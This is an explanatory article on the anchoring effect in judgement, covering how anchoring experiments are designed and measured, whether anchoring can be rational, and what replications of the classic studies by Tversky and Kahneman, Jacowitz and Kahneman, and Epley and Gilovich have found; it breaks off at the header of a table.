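# The anchoring effect: how arbitrary numbers shift judgements, and whether this can be rational

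## How anchoring experiments work and what a rational judge would do

The anchoring effect is the shift of a numerical judgement towards a number that the person considered beforehand, called the anchor. Someone who has just considered whether a house is worth more or less than £900,000 will usually value it more highly than someone who has considered whether it is worth more or less than £300,000. Psychologists find the effect in estimates of facts, such as the length of a river, and in the prices people state for things they might buy. It became famous in 1974, when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shifted people's estimates with a number from a wheel of fortune. Such a number carries no information about the thing being judged, so according to the standard theories of rational belief and choice, it should not affect the judgement.

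The term "anchor" comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical magnitudes. People who judge a series of weights or lengths tend to compare each one with the extremes of the series, which researchers called anchors. In 1958, Sherif, Taub and Hovland's *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* drew a parallel with social communication. A person who expects peaceful atomic power in five years, and then hears that experts expect it in ten at the earliest, may move to six or seven. Under other conditions, the person rejects the new figure and holds to the old one more firmly. Later research on numerical anchors is almost entirely about movement towards the anchor. That movement is sensible in the atomic power example, because an expert's forecast is evidence, but it is puzzling when the number is arbitrary, such as one chosen by spinning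 a wheel.

### The two-step design

Suppose researchers want to know how a number affects guesses about the weight of a cathedral's largest bell. They recruit 300 people who have never seen the bell and randomly assign each person to one of three groups. People in the low-anchor group first answer a comparative question, "Does the bell weigh more or less than 1,000 kilograms?", and then give their best estimate. People in the high-anchor group do the same with 5,000 kilograms. People in the control group only give an estimate. In this invented case, the median estimates are 1,800 kilograms in the low-anchor group, 3,400 in the high-anchor group and 2,500 in the control group.

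The inference depends on random assignment. Some people know a lot about bells and others know nothing, but because they are assigned at random, the groups' beliefs before the question differ only by chance. The control group shows what people estimate without an anchor. Many studies leave this group out, and then a gap between the high and low groups could come from only one of the anchors.

Researchers usually base the anchors on estimates from a separate calibration group that sees no anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, used the 15th and 85th percentiles of these estimates. This makes the anchors low or high without being absurd, and makes results comparable across questions. Grau and Bohner (2014), in *Anchoring Revisited*, asked 45 people in a pilot study to estimate 25 quantities and set the anchors half or one full standard deviation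 from the average answer. The pilot average for the length of the river Elbe was 393 kilometres, so the high anchors were 543 and 693 kilometres.

Some of the shift seems to happen when people answer the comparative question, before they give an estimate. In Grau and Bohner's first experiment, 27 per cent of answers placed the true value beyond an anchor one standard deviation from the mean. If people's beliefs had stayed as they were in the pilot study, the figure should have been about 16 per cent. Jacowitz and Kahneman had also found an anchoring-like bias in this first judgement.

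Grau and Bohner then split their participants by their answer to the comparative question. They found a very large anchoring effect among those who placed the value beyond the anchor and, overall, none among the rest. They concluded that people call to mind facts that fit their own answer. They may be right, but the groups created by this split were not randomly assigned. Even if the anchor influenced nobody, the people who say "more than 5,000 kilograms" would give high estimates, because they already thought the bell was heavy. The trustworthy comparison is between everyone who received the high anchor and everyone who received the low one, and there Grau and Bohner found the usual effect.

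Participants' beliefs about where the number came from matter as much as the number itself. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, give instructions for a classroom demonstration in which the experimenter says that a device like a wheel of fortune selected the anchors, so that people won't assume a sensible questioner would mention a number near the truth. But the experimenter actually sets the anchors one standard deviation above and below a calibration group's average estimate. Chance decides only which of the two anchors a person sees for a given question, so a participant who disbelieves the story about the device is partly right.

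The experimenter supplies all these anchors, but in other studies people produce their own. Someone guessing the boiling point of sea water may start from 100°C, knowing that fresh water boils at that temperature and sea water boils at a slightly higher one. This difference matters for explaining the effect, because people who produce a starting value usually know that it is wrong and in which direction. It also affects measurement, because the experimenter cannot assign such anchors at random and has to infer or ask what each person started from. Other studies use incidental anchors, which are numbers that people encounter but are not asked to compare with anything, as when they copy out pages of four-digit numbers before making an unrelated estimate.

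### Measuring the shift

Jacowitz and Kahneman also supplied the most common measure of size, the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate of high-anchor group − median estimate of low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the bell this is (3,400 − 1,800) ÷ (5,000 − 1,000), or 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the medians are as far apart as the anchors. The formula uses medians because a few extreme guesses can change an average a lot. With extreme anchors, the index can fall even when the shift in estimates grows. If the high anchor for the bell were 50,000 kilograms and the high-anchor median rose to 4,500, the index would fall to about 0.06.

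The other common measure is the standardised effect size, d, the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation of the estimates within the groups. Hedges' g corrects d for small samples, which tend to exaggerate it; with twenty participants, the correction reduces d by about 4 per cent. If d is 1 and the estimates follow a bell curve, a random member of the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than a random member of the low-anchor group about three times in four.

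In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) asked 732 Americans online about the average price of a double room in a four-star hotel in central Rome on one Saturday night. Some first considered whether it was lower or higher than $134, and others whether it was lower or higher than $546. Those who then gave a single figure answered $292 on average after the low anchor and $481 after the high one. The anchoring index was 0.53, within the range of 0 to 0.93 that Jacowitz and Kahneman had found for their questions, and the two averages differed by about 1.05 standard deviations.

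Other participants drew a histogram of how they thought the prices were spread, and the researchers calculated an average from it. The average was $339 in the low-anchor group, $418 in the high-anchor group and $363 in a control group without an anchor, so both anchors shifted the averages, and the high one shifted them more. The drawing task appears to have helped more when measured by the index, which dropped to 0.16, than by the standardised difference, which fell only to about 0.75 because the averages implied by the histograms varied less from person to person.

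The true average was $279.50, so the low anchor left people's estimates close to the truth and the high anchor left them about $200 too high. The anchoring effect measures how much the anchors influence estimates, not how wrong the estimates are. The influence in this experiment was also not clearly irrational. Holm and colleagues presented the two anchors without explanation, but they were the lowest and highest real prices for that night, so it was not foolish to take $546 as a hint about Roman hotels.

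### What a rational judge does with an irrelevant number

The hotel question has a right answer, but a question about the most a person would pay for a night there has none, or at least none that anyone else can look up. What counts as a rational response therefore differs between the two cases.

For beliefs the standard is Bayes' rule, which states how a new observation should change a probability. Let θ be the weight of the bell and a the number the judge has just seen:

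p(θ | a) = p(a | θ) × p(θ) ÷ p(a)

Here p(θ) is the probability the judge gives to a weight θ before seeing the number a, and p(θ | a) is the probability she gives it afterwards. If a wheel produced the number, it was equally likely to come up whatever the bell weighs. Then p(a | θ) equals p(a) for every weight, the two terms cancel, and the judge's beliefs stay the same, as does any estimate she derives from them. If the number was more likely to come up for heavy bells than for light ones, it is evidence and her estimate should change.

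An experimenter can test whether an arbitrary number shifts estimates without knowing anyone's prior beliefs. Random assignment makes the groups' prior beliefs alike on average, so two groups of Bayesians who saw different spins of the wheel would give the same spread of estimates, apart from sampling noise. A judge who knows nothing about bells may think the bell could weigh anything from 200 kilograms to 20 tonnes, but the spin should not change the probabilities she gives to those weights. The argument has a gap, because Bayesian theory assumes that the judge has a definite probability for every weight. A person with vaguer beliefs may find every figure between 2,000 and 3,000 kilograms equally defensible, and it is less clear that she would be irrational to name the one nearest to the last number she heard.

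For prices the relevant quantities are willingness to pay (WTP), the highest price at which a person would buy a good, and willingness to accept (WTA), the lowest payment for which she would sell it or put up with something unpleasant. In the textbook account her WTP is the price p that makes these two situations equally good:

u(with the good, wealth − p) = u(without the good, wealth)

The function u stands for her tastes. In this equation, p depends only on the good, her wealth and her tastes, so a question somebody asked her a minute earlier has no effect on it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec describe the underlying assumption as the belief that prices derive from "fundamental" values, which for consumers means the pleasure they expect from a product. They propose that a buyer has a range of acceptable prices rather than a single one.

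The general principle is invariance, which Tversky and Kahneman define in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) as the requirement that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". Their first example comes from a 1982 study of preferences between treatments for lung cancer. The share of people who preferred radiation to surgery rose from 18 to 44 per cent when the researchers gave the same statistics as deaths instead of survivals. Tversky and Kahneman derive the classical theory of risky choice from four principles, and treat invariance as the only one that every theorist accepts. The intuition behind it also applies to anchoring, because an anchoring question changes what comes before a purchase and none of the outcomes, though it does not quite redescribe the purchase.

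Anchoring is more complicated for prices than for beliefs, because a price that somebody mentions can hint at a product's quality or at what shops charge for it. A buyer who learns that a keyboard sells for $30 elsewhere has good reason not to pay $50. An anchor can therefore change what people will pay by changing their beliefs, without changing their tastes. Ariely and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking people to price an unpleasant noise that they had just heard and that has no market price.

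### Making people state their true price

Buyers have no reason to be careful if they are merely answering a question, and they have reason to understate what they would pay if they expect to haggle. Experimenters often use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure (BDM) to remove both problems. The buyer states the highest price she would pay, and a random device then draws a price. If the drawn price is at or below her figure, she buys at the drawn price. Otherwise she buys nothing. Her figure therefore affects whether she buys, but not how much she pays if she does.

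Take someone who values a good at 20:

| Price she states | Drawn price 9 | Drawn price 15 | Drawn price 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | buys, gains 11 | misses a gain of 5 | no purchase |
| 20 | buys, gains 11 | buys, gains 5 | no purchase |
| 30 | buys, gains 11 | buys, gains 5 | must buy, loses 7 |

If she states 30 she may have to buy at 27, and if she states 12 she may miss a bargain at 15. Stating 20 is never worse than either, whatever price the device draws. BDM therefore makes it best to state her true value, but it gives her little reason to work that value out precisely, because a small mistake loses her very little. If every price between 0 and 40 is equally likely, stating 22 costs her 0.05 on average and stating 30 costs her 1.25.

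Selling works the same way in reverse. In the noise experiments of Ariely and colleagues, students stated the lowest payment for which they would listen again, and a computer drew a payment between 5 and 100 cents. They heard the noise and received the drawn payment only if that payment was higher than their figure. The researchers told them that the best strategy was to state their true minimum. After each answer, the computer asked whether they would also accept 5 cents less or 5 cents more, and asked them to reconsider if their replies did not fit the figure they had stated.

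This care is necessary because people misunderstand the procedure. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) ran a simple experiment that failed to measure participants' preference, which the researchers already knew. They traced the failure to participants who had misunderstood the rules of the task, and warned against assuming that choices always reveal preferences. In an anchoring experiment, a confused participant may treat the anchor as a suggested answer.

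Researchers disagree about how much confusion explains. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) tested whether it accounts for another anomaly, the tendency of owners to state higher values for a good than buyers do. The gap remained among participants who had shown that they understood a price-list version of BDM. This result concerns ownership, not anchors, but it makes it harder to attribute every odd price to confusion.

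### Four ways to reconcile anchoring with rationality

Tversky and Kahneman list the main reasons economists expect people to behave rationally on the whole: people pursue their goals effectively when they have incentives and chances to learn, competition weeds out those who choose badly, and most people find the axioms of rational choice compelling. They still concluded that no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate. There are four ways to resist that conclusion in the case of anchoring.

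One explanation is that the number provides information. In ordinary conversation people mention figures for a reason, so a participant who has no idea of the answer may sensibly suppose that the experimenter's figure is near it. Jacowitz and Kahneman, whom Holm and colleagues quote, wrote of a hint that "subjects clutching at straws quite reasonably use". If this fully explains the effect, the effect should vanish once people are convinced that the number is random. Mussweiler and colleagues think it cannot be the full explanation, because anchors still work when they are ostensibly random or absurdly extreme. The strength of the evidence from random anchors depends largely on whether participants believed what the experimenter told them about the wheel.

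Another account holds that people start at the anchor and move away in steps, checking after each one whether the new value seems right. Every step takes time and effort and improves the estimate by less than the one before, so at some point another step is not worth the effort. That point will usually lie on the anchor's side of the best answer. Stopping there is resource-rational, meaning optimal once the time and effort of thinking are taken into account. The account implies that people who have more at stake should adjust further. Mussweiler and colleagues report that a prize for the best estimate did not reduce the effect, although a prize that only one person can win is a weak incentive for everyone else. It is harder for this account to explain why anybody would start from a number off a wheel when they could make a first guess of their own with almost no effort.

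According to the scale-distortion account, an anchor changes the numbers people use to express their beliefs, but not the beliefs themselves. Holm and colleagues compare this to entering a room on a cold winter day, when the room feels warmer than it is. To someone who has just thought about 1,000 kilograms, 2,500 sounds like a lot, so if they picture a fairly heavy bell, they describe it with a smaller number. People in the high-anchor and low-anchor groups would then have the same bell in mind and disagree only about which number describes it. If so, the effect should disappear when they answer without numbers, for instance by picking from a row of vans the one that could just carry the bell. The anchor would not have misled them about the bell, but someone relying on their figures would still order the wrong crane.

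The last reply is that anchors do move stated prices, but not enough to matter. On this view, when people trade real goods for real money, the shift is so small that economists can keep treating preferences as fixed. Holm and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis, a pooled study of many experiments on willingness to pay, which found moderate effects overall, with larger ones in the early studies and smaller ones where the anchor was explicitly random. This argument supports the usefulness of the theory more than the rationality of any buyer, because invariance allows no shift at all. It also doesn't explain the effects on factual estimates, which can be as large as the one for the Roman hotel.

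## The wheel of fortune: random numbers and factual estimates

The most famous anchoring experiment takes up a single paragraph of a review article, Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The article describes three mental shortcuts that people use to judge probabilities and quantities, and the errors each one produces. The shortcuts are judging by resemblance, judging by how easily examples come to mind, and starting from an initial value and adjusting it. Tversky and Kahneman used the wheel of fortune as their first demonstration that people adjust too little.

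### The wheel and the United Nations

The participants estimated various percentages, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants first said whether this number was higher or lower than the true percentage, and then moved up or down from the number to reach their estimate.

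Groups that got a 10 on the United Nations question gave a median estimate of 25 per cent, and groups that got a 65 gave a median of 45 per cent. The anchoring index is therefore:

(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.36

African countries made up about a third of the UN's members at the time, so people given the low number guessed somewhat too low, and those given the high number were too high by a larger margin. Tversky and Kahneman report no control group, so one of the anchors could account for most of the 20-point gap.

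Tversky and Kahneman also paid people for accuracy, but report only that payoffs "did not reduce the anchoring effect". That would count against the idea that people stop adjusting early to save effort. But they don't give the size of the payoffs, the number of people who could earn them or the estimates those people gave. A payment of a few cents might change nothing even if effort were the whole explanation, and a small experiment could easily miss a moderate reduction.

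The article does not give the number of participants, who they were or how widely their answers varied, so nobody can calculate a standardised effect size from it. It also gives results for only one of the percentages that participants estimated. The format partly explains these omissions, since Tversky and Kahneman (1983) later described the article as a review of research that had begun in 1969.

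Kahneman's later account, quoted in the blog post *The Irrationality of Price Anchoring* (2011), adds a few of the missing details. The participants were University of Oregon students, who took part in small groups. Kahneman or Tversky stood in front of each group, spun the wheel and asked everyone to write down the number. The wheel was marked from 0 to 100, but the two men had rigged it to stop only at 10 or 65.

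The rigging does little harm in itself, because neither number had anything to do with the United Nations. But the article describes a spin for each quantity, and a group that kept seeing the same two numbers might have become suspicious. Everyone in a group also saw the same spin, so if there were only a few groups, chance differences between them could explain part of the gap. Readers cannot check this.

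The instructions are a bigger problem, because the experimenters told participants to move up or down from the wheel's number. This makes the experiment weak evidence that people adjust from an arbitrary number without being told to. Some participants may also have reasoned that if the experimenters wanted them to start from 65, it was probably a sensible place to start, even though it came from a wheel.

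### When the starting number comes from the problem

Tversky and Kahneman's next demonstration needed no wheel. They gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw

8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1

and the other saw

1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8.

Both products equal 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one.

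In five seconds, most people can do a few multiplications from the left and then have to guess the rest. After three multiplications, a student with the descending sequence has reached 1,680 and a student with the ascending sequence has reached 24. Both groups guessed too low, and the group with the ascending sequence guessed lower, as predicted if students start from a partial result like these and don't raise it enough.

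The difference between the two orders is better evidence of anchoring than the low estimates are. Students might have guessed far too low for other reasons, even with no partial result to start from. It is harder to explain without anchoring why one order produced a median more than four times as high as the other, though the article again gives no group sizes.

Unlike in the wheel experiment, the students produced their own starting numbers and answered no comparative question, so there is no anchoring index to calculate. More importantly for rationality, a partial product is relevant to the answer, whereas a number from a wheel is not and should be given no weight. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, interpret the students' result as a sign that people give the early numbers too much weight.

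A student who has reached 1,680 and a student who has reached 24 know different things about the product, so their different guesses are neither surprising nor obviously unreasonable. Their mistake is to allow too little for the remaining multiplications. The student at 24 still has to multiply by 5, 6, 7 and 8, and even multiplying by 5 four times would give 15,000.

Tversky and Kahneman used the same explanation for some odd preferences among bets. In a study by Maya Bar-Hillel, people could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90 per cent red, with the marble put back each time. Most preferred the run of seven, although its probability is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which makes it the slightly worse bet. Perhaps people start from 90 per cent and don't come down far enough. The study did not test this interpretation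 directly, because it did not vary the starting number while keeping the true probability the same.

### Fifteen questions with measured anchors

Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 study was much more systematic. In an earlier report to the US Air Force office that funded the research, Kahneman (1991) lists the anchors, median estimates and anchoring index for all fifteen questions.

The participants were 156 students on an introductory psychology course at Berkeley. Answers from 53 of them, the calibration group, determined the anchors. The other 103 saw high anchors on about half the questions and low anchors on the rest. After each comparative question, they estimated the quantity, without being told to move up or down from the anchor.

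One question was about the length of the Mississippi, which is roughly 2,300 miles. The calibration group's median answer was 800 miles. Students who had first considered 70 miles gave a median of 300, and students who had considered 2,000 miles gave a median of 1,500, for an index of 0.62.

The index averaged just under 0.5 across the fifteen questions but varied widely. It was highest for the population of Chicago, at 0.93, where anchors of 200,000 and 5 million produced median estimates of 600,000 and 5.05 million. It was lowest for a question about where Abraham Lincoln came in the order of American presidents. The median was 16, the right answer, whether the anchor was 7 or 17. The two groups' answers still differed on a test that compares the ranks of all the answers, so the anchors had affected some students without moving the median.

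The students also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, and the index was higher for questions where they were less confident. The correlation between the index and average confidence was −0.82 among the students who saw anchors and −0.68 in the calibration group. The second figure is easier to interpret because the calibration group saw no anchors that could have changed their confidence. Kahneman also split the anchored students into a more confident half and a less confident half on each question. The index was lower for the more confident half on fourteen of the fifteen questions, and averaged 0.33 for the more confident half and 0.58 for the less confident half.

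This pattern fits most explanations of anchoring. Someone who knows little about a river finds a wide range of lengths plausible, so she might stop adjusting early. She also has good reason to pay attention to any hint.

High anchors had more effect than low ones in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study. This may be partly because most of these quantities cannot fall below zero but have no obvious upper limit, which leaves more room for estimates to rise. The comparison depends on how the effect is measured, though. On the Mississippi question, the high anchor raised the median by 700 miles and the low anchor lowered it by 500. But the low anchor was closer to the calibration median, and estimates moved 68 per cent of the way towards it, compared with 58 per cent for the high anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman's method lets researchers convert each estimate into a percentile of the calibration group's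 answers, which puts shifts in both directions on a common scale.

### The same questions in 36 samples

Four of these questions later became part of the Many Labs project, which tested whether well-known psychology findings hold up in new samples. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), retested 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They collected 27 of the samples in laboratories and 9 online, and 11 came from outside the United States.

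The researchers turned the anchoring questions into statements. They told some participants that Mount Everest was higher than 2,000 feet and others that it was lower than 45,500 feet, rather than asking whether it was higher or lower than some figure. They then asked everyone for its height. The table gives the low-anchor figure first in each pair.

| Question | Anchors | Medians, 1995 study | Index | Means, Many Labs | Index from means |
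| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 / 45,500 | 8,000 / 42,550 | 0.79 | 11,800 / 34,500 | 0.52 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 / 5 million | 600,000 / 5.05 million | 0.93 | 1.03 million / 3.00 million | 0.41 |
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 / 50,000 | 1,000 / 40,000 | 0.78 | 3,200 / 26,700 | 0.47 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 / 6,000 | 2,600 / 4,000 | 0.31 | 2,850 / 3,990 | 0.25 |

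The effect appeared on all four questions. It ranged from about 1.2 standard deviations for the distance to New York to about 2.4 for the number of births. Klein and colleagues put the original effect at 0.93, and Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, therefore describe the replication as stronger than the original. But the gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups, measured in feet, people, births and miles, was smaller than in 1995 on every question.

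Both descriptions can be right, because the standardised effect size divides the gap by the spread of the answers. People who know that Everest is lower than 45,500 feet are unlikely to guess 100,000, and fewer wild guesses mean a smaller spread. The two standardised figures also come from different calculations. As Klein and colleagues note, the original figure is an average over all fifteen questions, in a study with a different design. Three of the four questions they repeated had the highest indices in 1995. So the larger number does not mean that anchoring is stronger than Jacowitz and Kahneman thought.

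Anchoring was one of ten effects in the project that replicated consistently. Across the 13 effects, results generally differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between those in the United States and elsewhere.

### Did people take the number for a hint?

These results leave little doubt that a number in a question can shift factual estimates a long way, and that the effect replicates. It is less clear how many participants took the number for a hint. Chapman and Johnson say that researchers use obviously uninformative anchors to rule out this explanation, but neither the Berkeley study nor Many Labs used anchors that looked random.

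The Many Labs anchors appeared in true statements about the answer. Taken literally, these statements should have moved estimates away from the anchors. Learning that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet rules out only very low heights, so it can only raise a Bayesian's average estimate, and learning that it is lower than 45,500 feet can only reduce that estimate. Yet the people who learned that it was higher than 2,000 feet guessed about 22,700 feet lower, on average, than the others. Either participants assumed that whoever chose the limit had put it fairly near the true height, or the number affected them in some way unrelated to its meaning.

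A wheel of fortune ought to separate these possibilities, but Tversky and Kahneman do not report whether their participants believed the number was random. Later experiments suggest that the source of the number matters. Yoon and colleagues cite 2013 work by Frederick, Mochon and Danilowitz on general-knowledge questions. Anchors had less effect when they were explicitly random, such as digits from the serial number of a receipt in the participant's wallet, than when they were simply part of the question.

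In two experiments with arbitrary anchors, Chapman and Johnson asked participants whether they had found the anchor informative. Those who said yes showed a larger anchoring effect than those who said no in one experiment, and a smaller effect in the other. Those who said no still showed an effect in both. If people can report accurately on what influenced them, this counts against the idea that anchoring occurs only because people take the anchor as a hint.

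## Freezing vodka and election dates: adjusting from a starting value

Tversky and Kahneman explained the wheel of fortune result by proposing that people start from the number and adjust too little. They didn't explain what makes people stop adjusting. Psychologists later proposed that people stop as soon as they reach a value that seems plausible. They first looked for evidence in questions where people come up with the starting number themselves.

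### Stopping at the first plausible value

In the insufficient adjustment model, a person tests whether a value seems plausible and, if it doesn't, adjusts it and tests again. The first value that seems plausible becomes her estimate.

Suppose someone wants to know the temperature at which vodka freezes. She knows that water freezes at 0°C and that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature, and she finds anything between −10°C and −40°C plausible. If she starts at 0 and moves down 4 degrees at a time, she rejects 0, −4 and −8 and stops at −12, the first value in her plausible range. The middle of that range is −25, close to the true figure of about −27.

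Someone else with the same range might remember that pure alcohol freezes at −114°C and work upwards in the same 4-degree steps. He rejects −42 and stops at −38. Both people find the same temperatures plausible, but their estimates differ by 26 degrees, nearly the full width of the range.

Step size makes little difference if the steps are small compared with the range, because people always stop less than one step inside it. The width of the range matters more. A bartender who finds only −24 to −30 plausible would stop at −24, three degrees from the middle. Wilson, Houston and colleagues credit a 1984 paper by Quattrone and others with the idea that people stop just inside the plausible range.

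An estimate at the edge of the range is a poor summary of what the person believes. If the true temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and −40, a guess of −12 will be wrong by 13 degrees on average, and a guess of −24 by only 7.5. Three more steps would take her from −12 to −24, so whether stopping early is optimal depends on how much time or effort those steps take.

### Starting values that people supply themselves

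The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich looked for this kind of adjustment in a series of papers between 2001 and 2006. They asked people when George Washington was elected president. Many Americans don't know, but they do know that the country declared independence in 1776 and that the election came later. They also asked how long Mars takes to orbit the sun and how long an elephant is pregnant. People can start from Earth's 365 days for the first and a human pregnancy's nine months for the second. As with the boiling point of sea water, people know which way to adjust from these numbers.

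In Epley and Gilovich's *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants described how they reached their answers, and they mentioned adjusting only when they had produced the starting value themselves. This suggests that they adjusted only in those cases, but people may reconstruct sensible reasoning afterwards, which is easier for the Washington question than for a number supplied by the experimenter.

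Epley and Gilovich also tried to change how readily people accepted a value by having some participants nod while they answered and others shake their heads. If nodding makes people more willing to accept whatever value they have in mind, they should stop adjusting sooner. The nodders did adjust less from their own starting values, but head movements made no difference when the experimenter supplied the anchor. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) describe similar results from Epley and Gilovich's other experiments. Alcohol reduced adjustment, and people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, adjusted more, but again only from self-generated anchors.

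The second paper, *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), pointed out that nearly all the earlier evidence for insufficient adjustment came from experiments with supplied anchors, where Epley and Gilovich thought that people did not adjust at all. They found that people do adjust from starting values they come up with themselves, but tend not to adjust far enough.

In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich tested whether people adjust too little from an anchor because they stop at the first plausible value. If so, their estimates should lie in the half of the plausible range nearer the anchor. Epley and Gilovich found this for anchors people generated themselves but not for anchors they were given. They concluded that people stop at the first plausible value unless they are able and willing to search for a better one.

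*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that people also stay near an anchor because they avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. In one of its experiments, participants adjusted less if they had first considered whether the outcome would be within a smaller distance of the anchor. For vodka, this would be like first asking one person whether the answer is within 5 degrees of zero and another whether it is within 40. The first person might then see a move of 12 degrees as large, even if she has the energy to keep thinking. But the question about 5 degrees may also act as a hint or a second anchor, so this experiment alone doesn't show that people adjust less because large moves feel extreme.

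Experimenters can't assign self-generated anchors at random, and their results also come from a selected group of participants, which is a further weakness. Researchers reasonably exclude people who did not know the intended starting value, because someone who doesn't know the date 1776 can't adjust from it. In one of the 2001 experiments, this removed about a fifth of the participants.

### Repeating the experiments

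Attempts to repeat these results have mostly failed. In 2005, Epley and Gilovich reported that warning people about anchoring made them adjust further from their own starting values. They tested this on 48 people at a train station in the Boston area. If half of them received the warning, the effect would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That would be a large effect for a one-paragraph warning.

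Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the study with 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents. The warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, reduced it in another and made no difference in the third. These results differed by more than chance would easily explain, but the warning had no overall effect. The three samples together included about twelve times as many people as the original study.

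Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) reported three more replications, with 657 people in total, in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*. They tested whether the size of the anchoring effect depends on warnings, need for cognition, or cognitive load, which researchers create by giving people a second mental task to do at the same time. The anchoring effect was robust, and none of the three factors changed its size, whether the anchors were self-generated or supplied.

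FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps a public record of replications. Its entry for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* classifies these 2024 results as mixed and lists one other replication, by Kroworsch and colleagues in 2021, as failed. These replications did not test alcohol or head movements, so support for those results is unchanged. But the general claim was that anything that makes people think harder moves them further from their own starting value, and three factors that should do this no longer appear to.

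### Not knowing which way to go

By 2006 many psychologists had accepted that there were two kinds of anchoring. They thought people adjusted from numbers they produced themselves, while supplied numbers brought to mind facts that fitted them, a process known as selective accessibility. The main evidence was that rewarding accuracy made people adjust more from self-generated anchors but not from supplied ones.

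Simmons and colleagues thought that the rewards had failed for a simpler reason. They imagine someone estimating the number of hairs on a buffalo after seeing the number 500,000. She guesses that the truth is higher and says 520,000. If she then learns that she will be paid for accuracy, she has no reason to go higher still, and she may even move back towards 500,000 because she worries that she went the wrong way. Someone who started from 10 hairs would know that the true number was higher.

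They first checked whether people think this way. They asked 198 students whether Miami's average high temperature in August was higher or lower than an anchor of either 86°F or 10°F, and then asked them to estimate it. The students then said whether they thought their estimate was too high or too low. Of those who saw 10°F, which is obviously too cold, 60 per cent thought they had adjusted too little, compared with 41 per cent of those who saw 86°F.

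The next experiment tested whether rewards work when people know whether to adjust up or down. The researchers gave 249 students ten questions with supplied anchors. For example, half the students had to judge whether the Mississippi was longer or shorter than 1,200 miles, while the researchers told the others that it was longer. Some students in each group could also win $100 for the most accurate answers. Among students who knew the direction, the prize moved estimates away from the anchors and reduced the anchoring effect on all ten questions. It had no effect on students who had to work out the direction themselves. Knowing the direction in itself also reduced the average anchoring index, calculated here from means, from 0.51 to 0.32.

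Simmons and colleagues also showed the reverse with a self-generated anchor. They asked some people for the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human, and others for the average body temperature of a bobcat. Both groups were likely to start from normal human temperature, 98.6°F, but only the first could be sure whether to adjust up or down. Everyone could then revise their estimate, and an accurate one earned entry into a $100 draw. Among the 225 people who knew the normal temperature and said they had used it, those asked about humans moved their estimates further from it by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, while those asked about bobcats moved theirs back towards it by about a fifth.

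The evidence that the money caused these changes is weaker than it looks. In the bobcat experiment, and in a similar one with supplied anchors, everyone got the reward and a second look at their answers at the same time, so the second look alone might have caused the changes. Two other experiments, including the one with the $100 prize, compared separate groups with and without rewards. The key result in the larger one only just reached statistical significance, and the other had 57 participants. The bobcat result is still hard to explain if nobody adjusts, because people who started from the same number revised in opposite directions, depending on whether they knew if the true value was higher or lower.

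This also weakens one of the arguments from the wheel of fortune experiment. Tversky and Kahneman's payoffs may have failed to reduce anchoring because participants were unsure whether the true percentage was above or below the wheel's number. Simmons and colleagues think people both adjust from anchors and recall facts that match them, partly because considering a number makes values near it seem more plausible. The adjustment loop cannot explain this, since it treats the plausible range as fixed.

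### Giving people less time

If adjustment happens in steps, it takes time, and people who have to answer quickly should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this idea into a formula:

adjustment after time t = strength × ⌊t ÷ pause⌋, up to a maximum of strength × number

Strength is the size of each step, pause is the time each step takes, and number is how many steps the person takes before she is satisfied. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If the person guessing vodka's freezing point moves 4 degrees every 2 seconds and needs three steps, she is at −8 after 5 seconds and reaches −12 after 6. A deadline of 3 seconds would leave her at −4.

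A deadline matters only if it comes before she would have stopped anyway. If each step takes a tenth of a second, she finishes in 0.3 seconds, so a 3-second deadline would not interrupt her. The model does not specify how long a step takes, so a failure to find an effect of time can always be explained by a deadline that was too generous. Röseler and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using very different time limits in four studies with 898 participants in total. They preregistered the studies, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance.

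| Study | Participants | Task | Time allowed | Anchoring effect | Effect of time on anchoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
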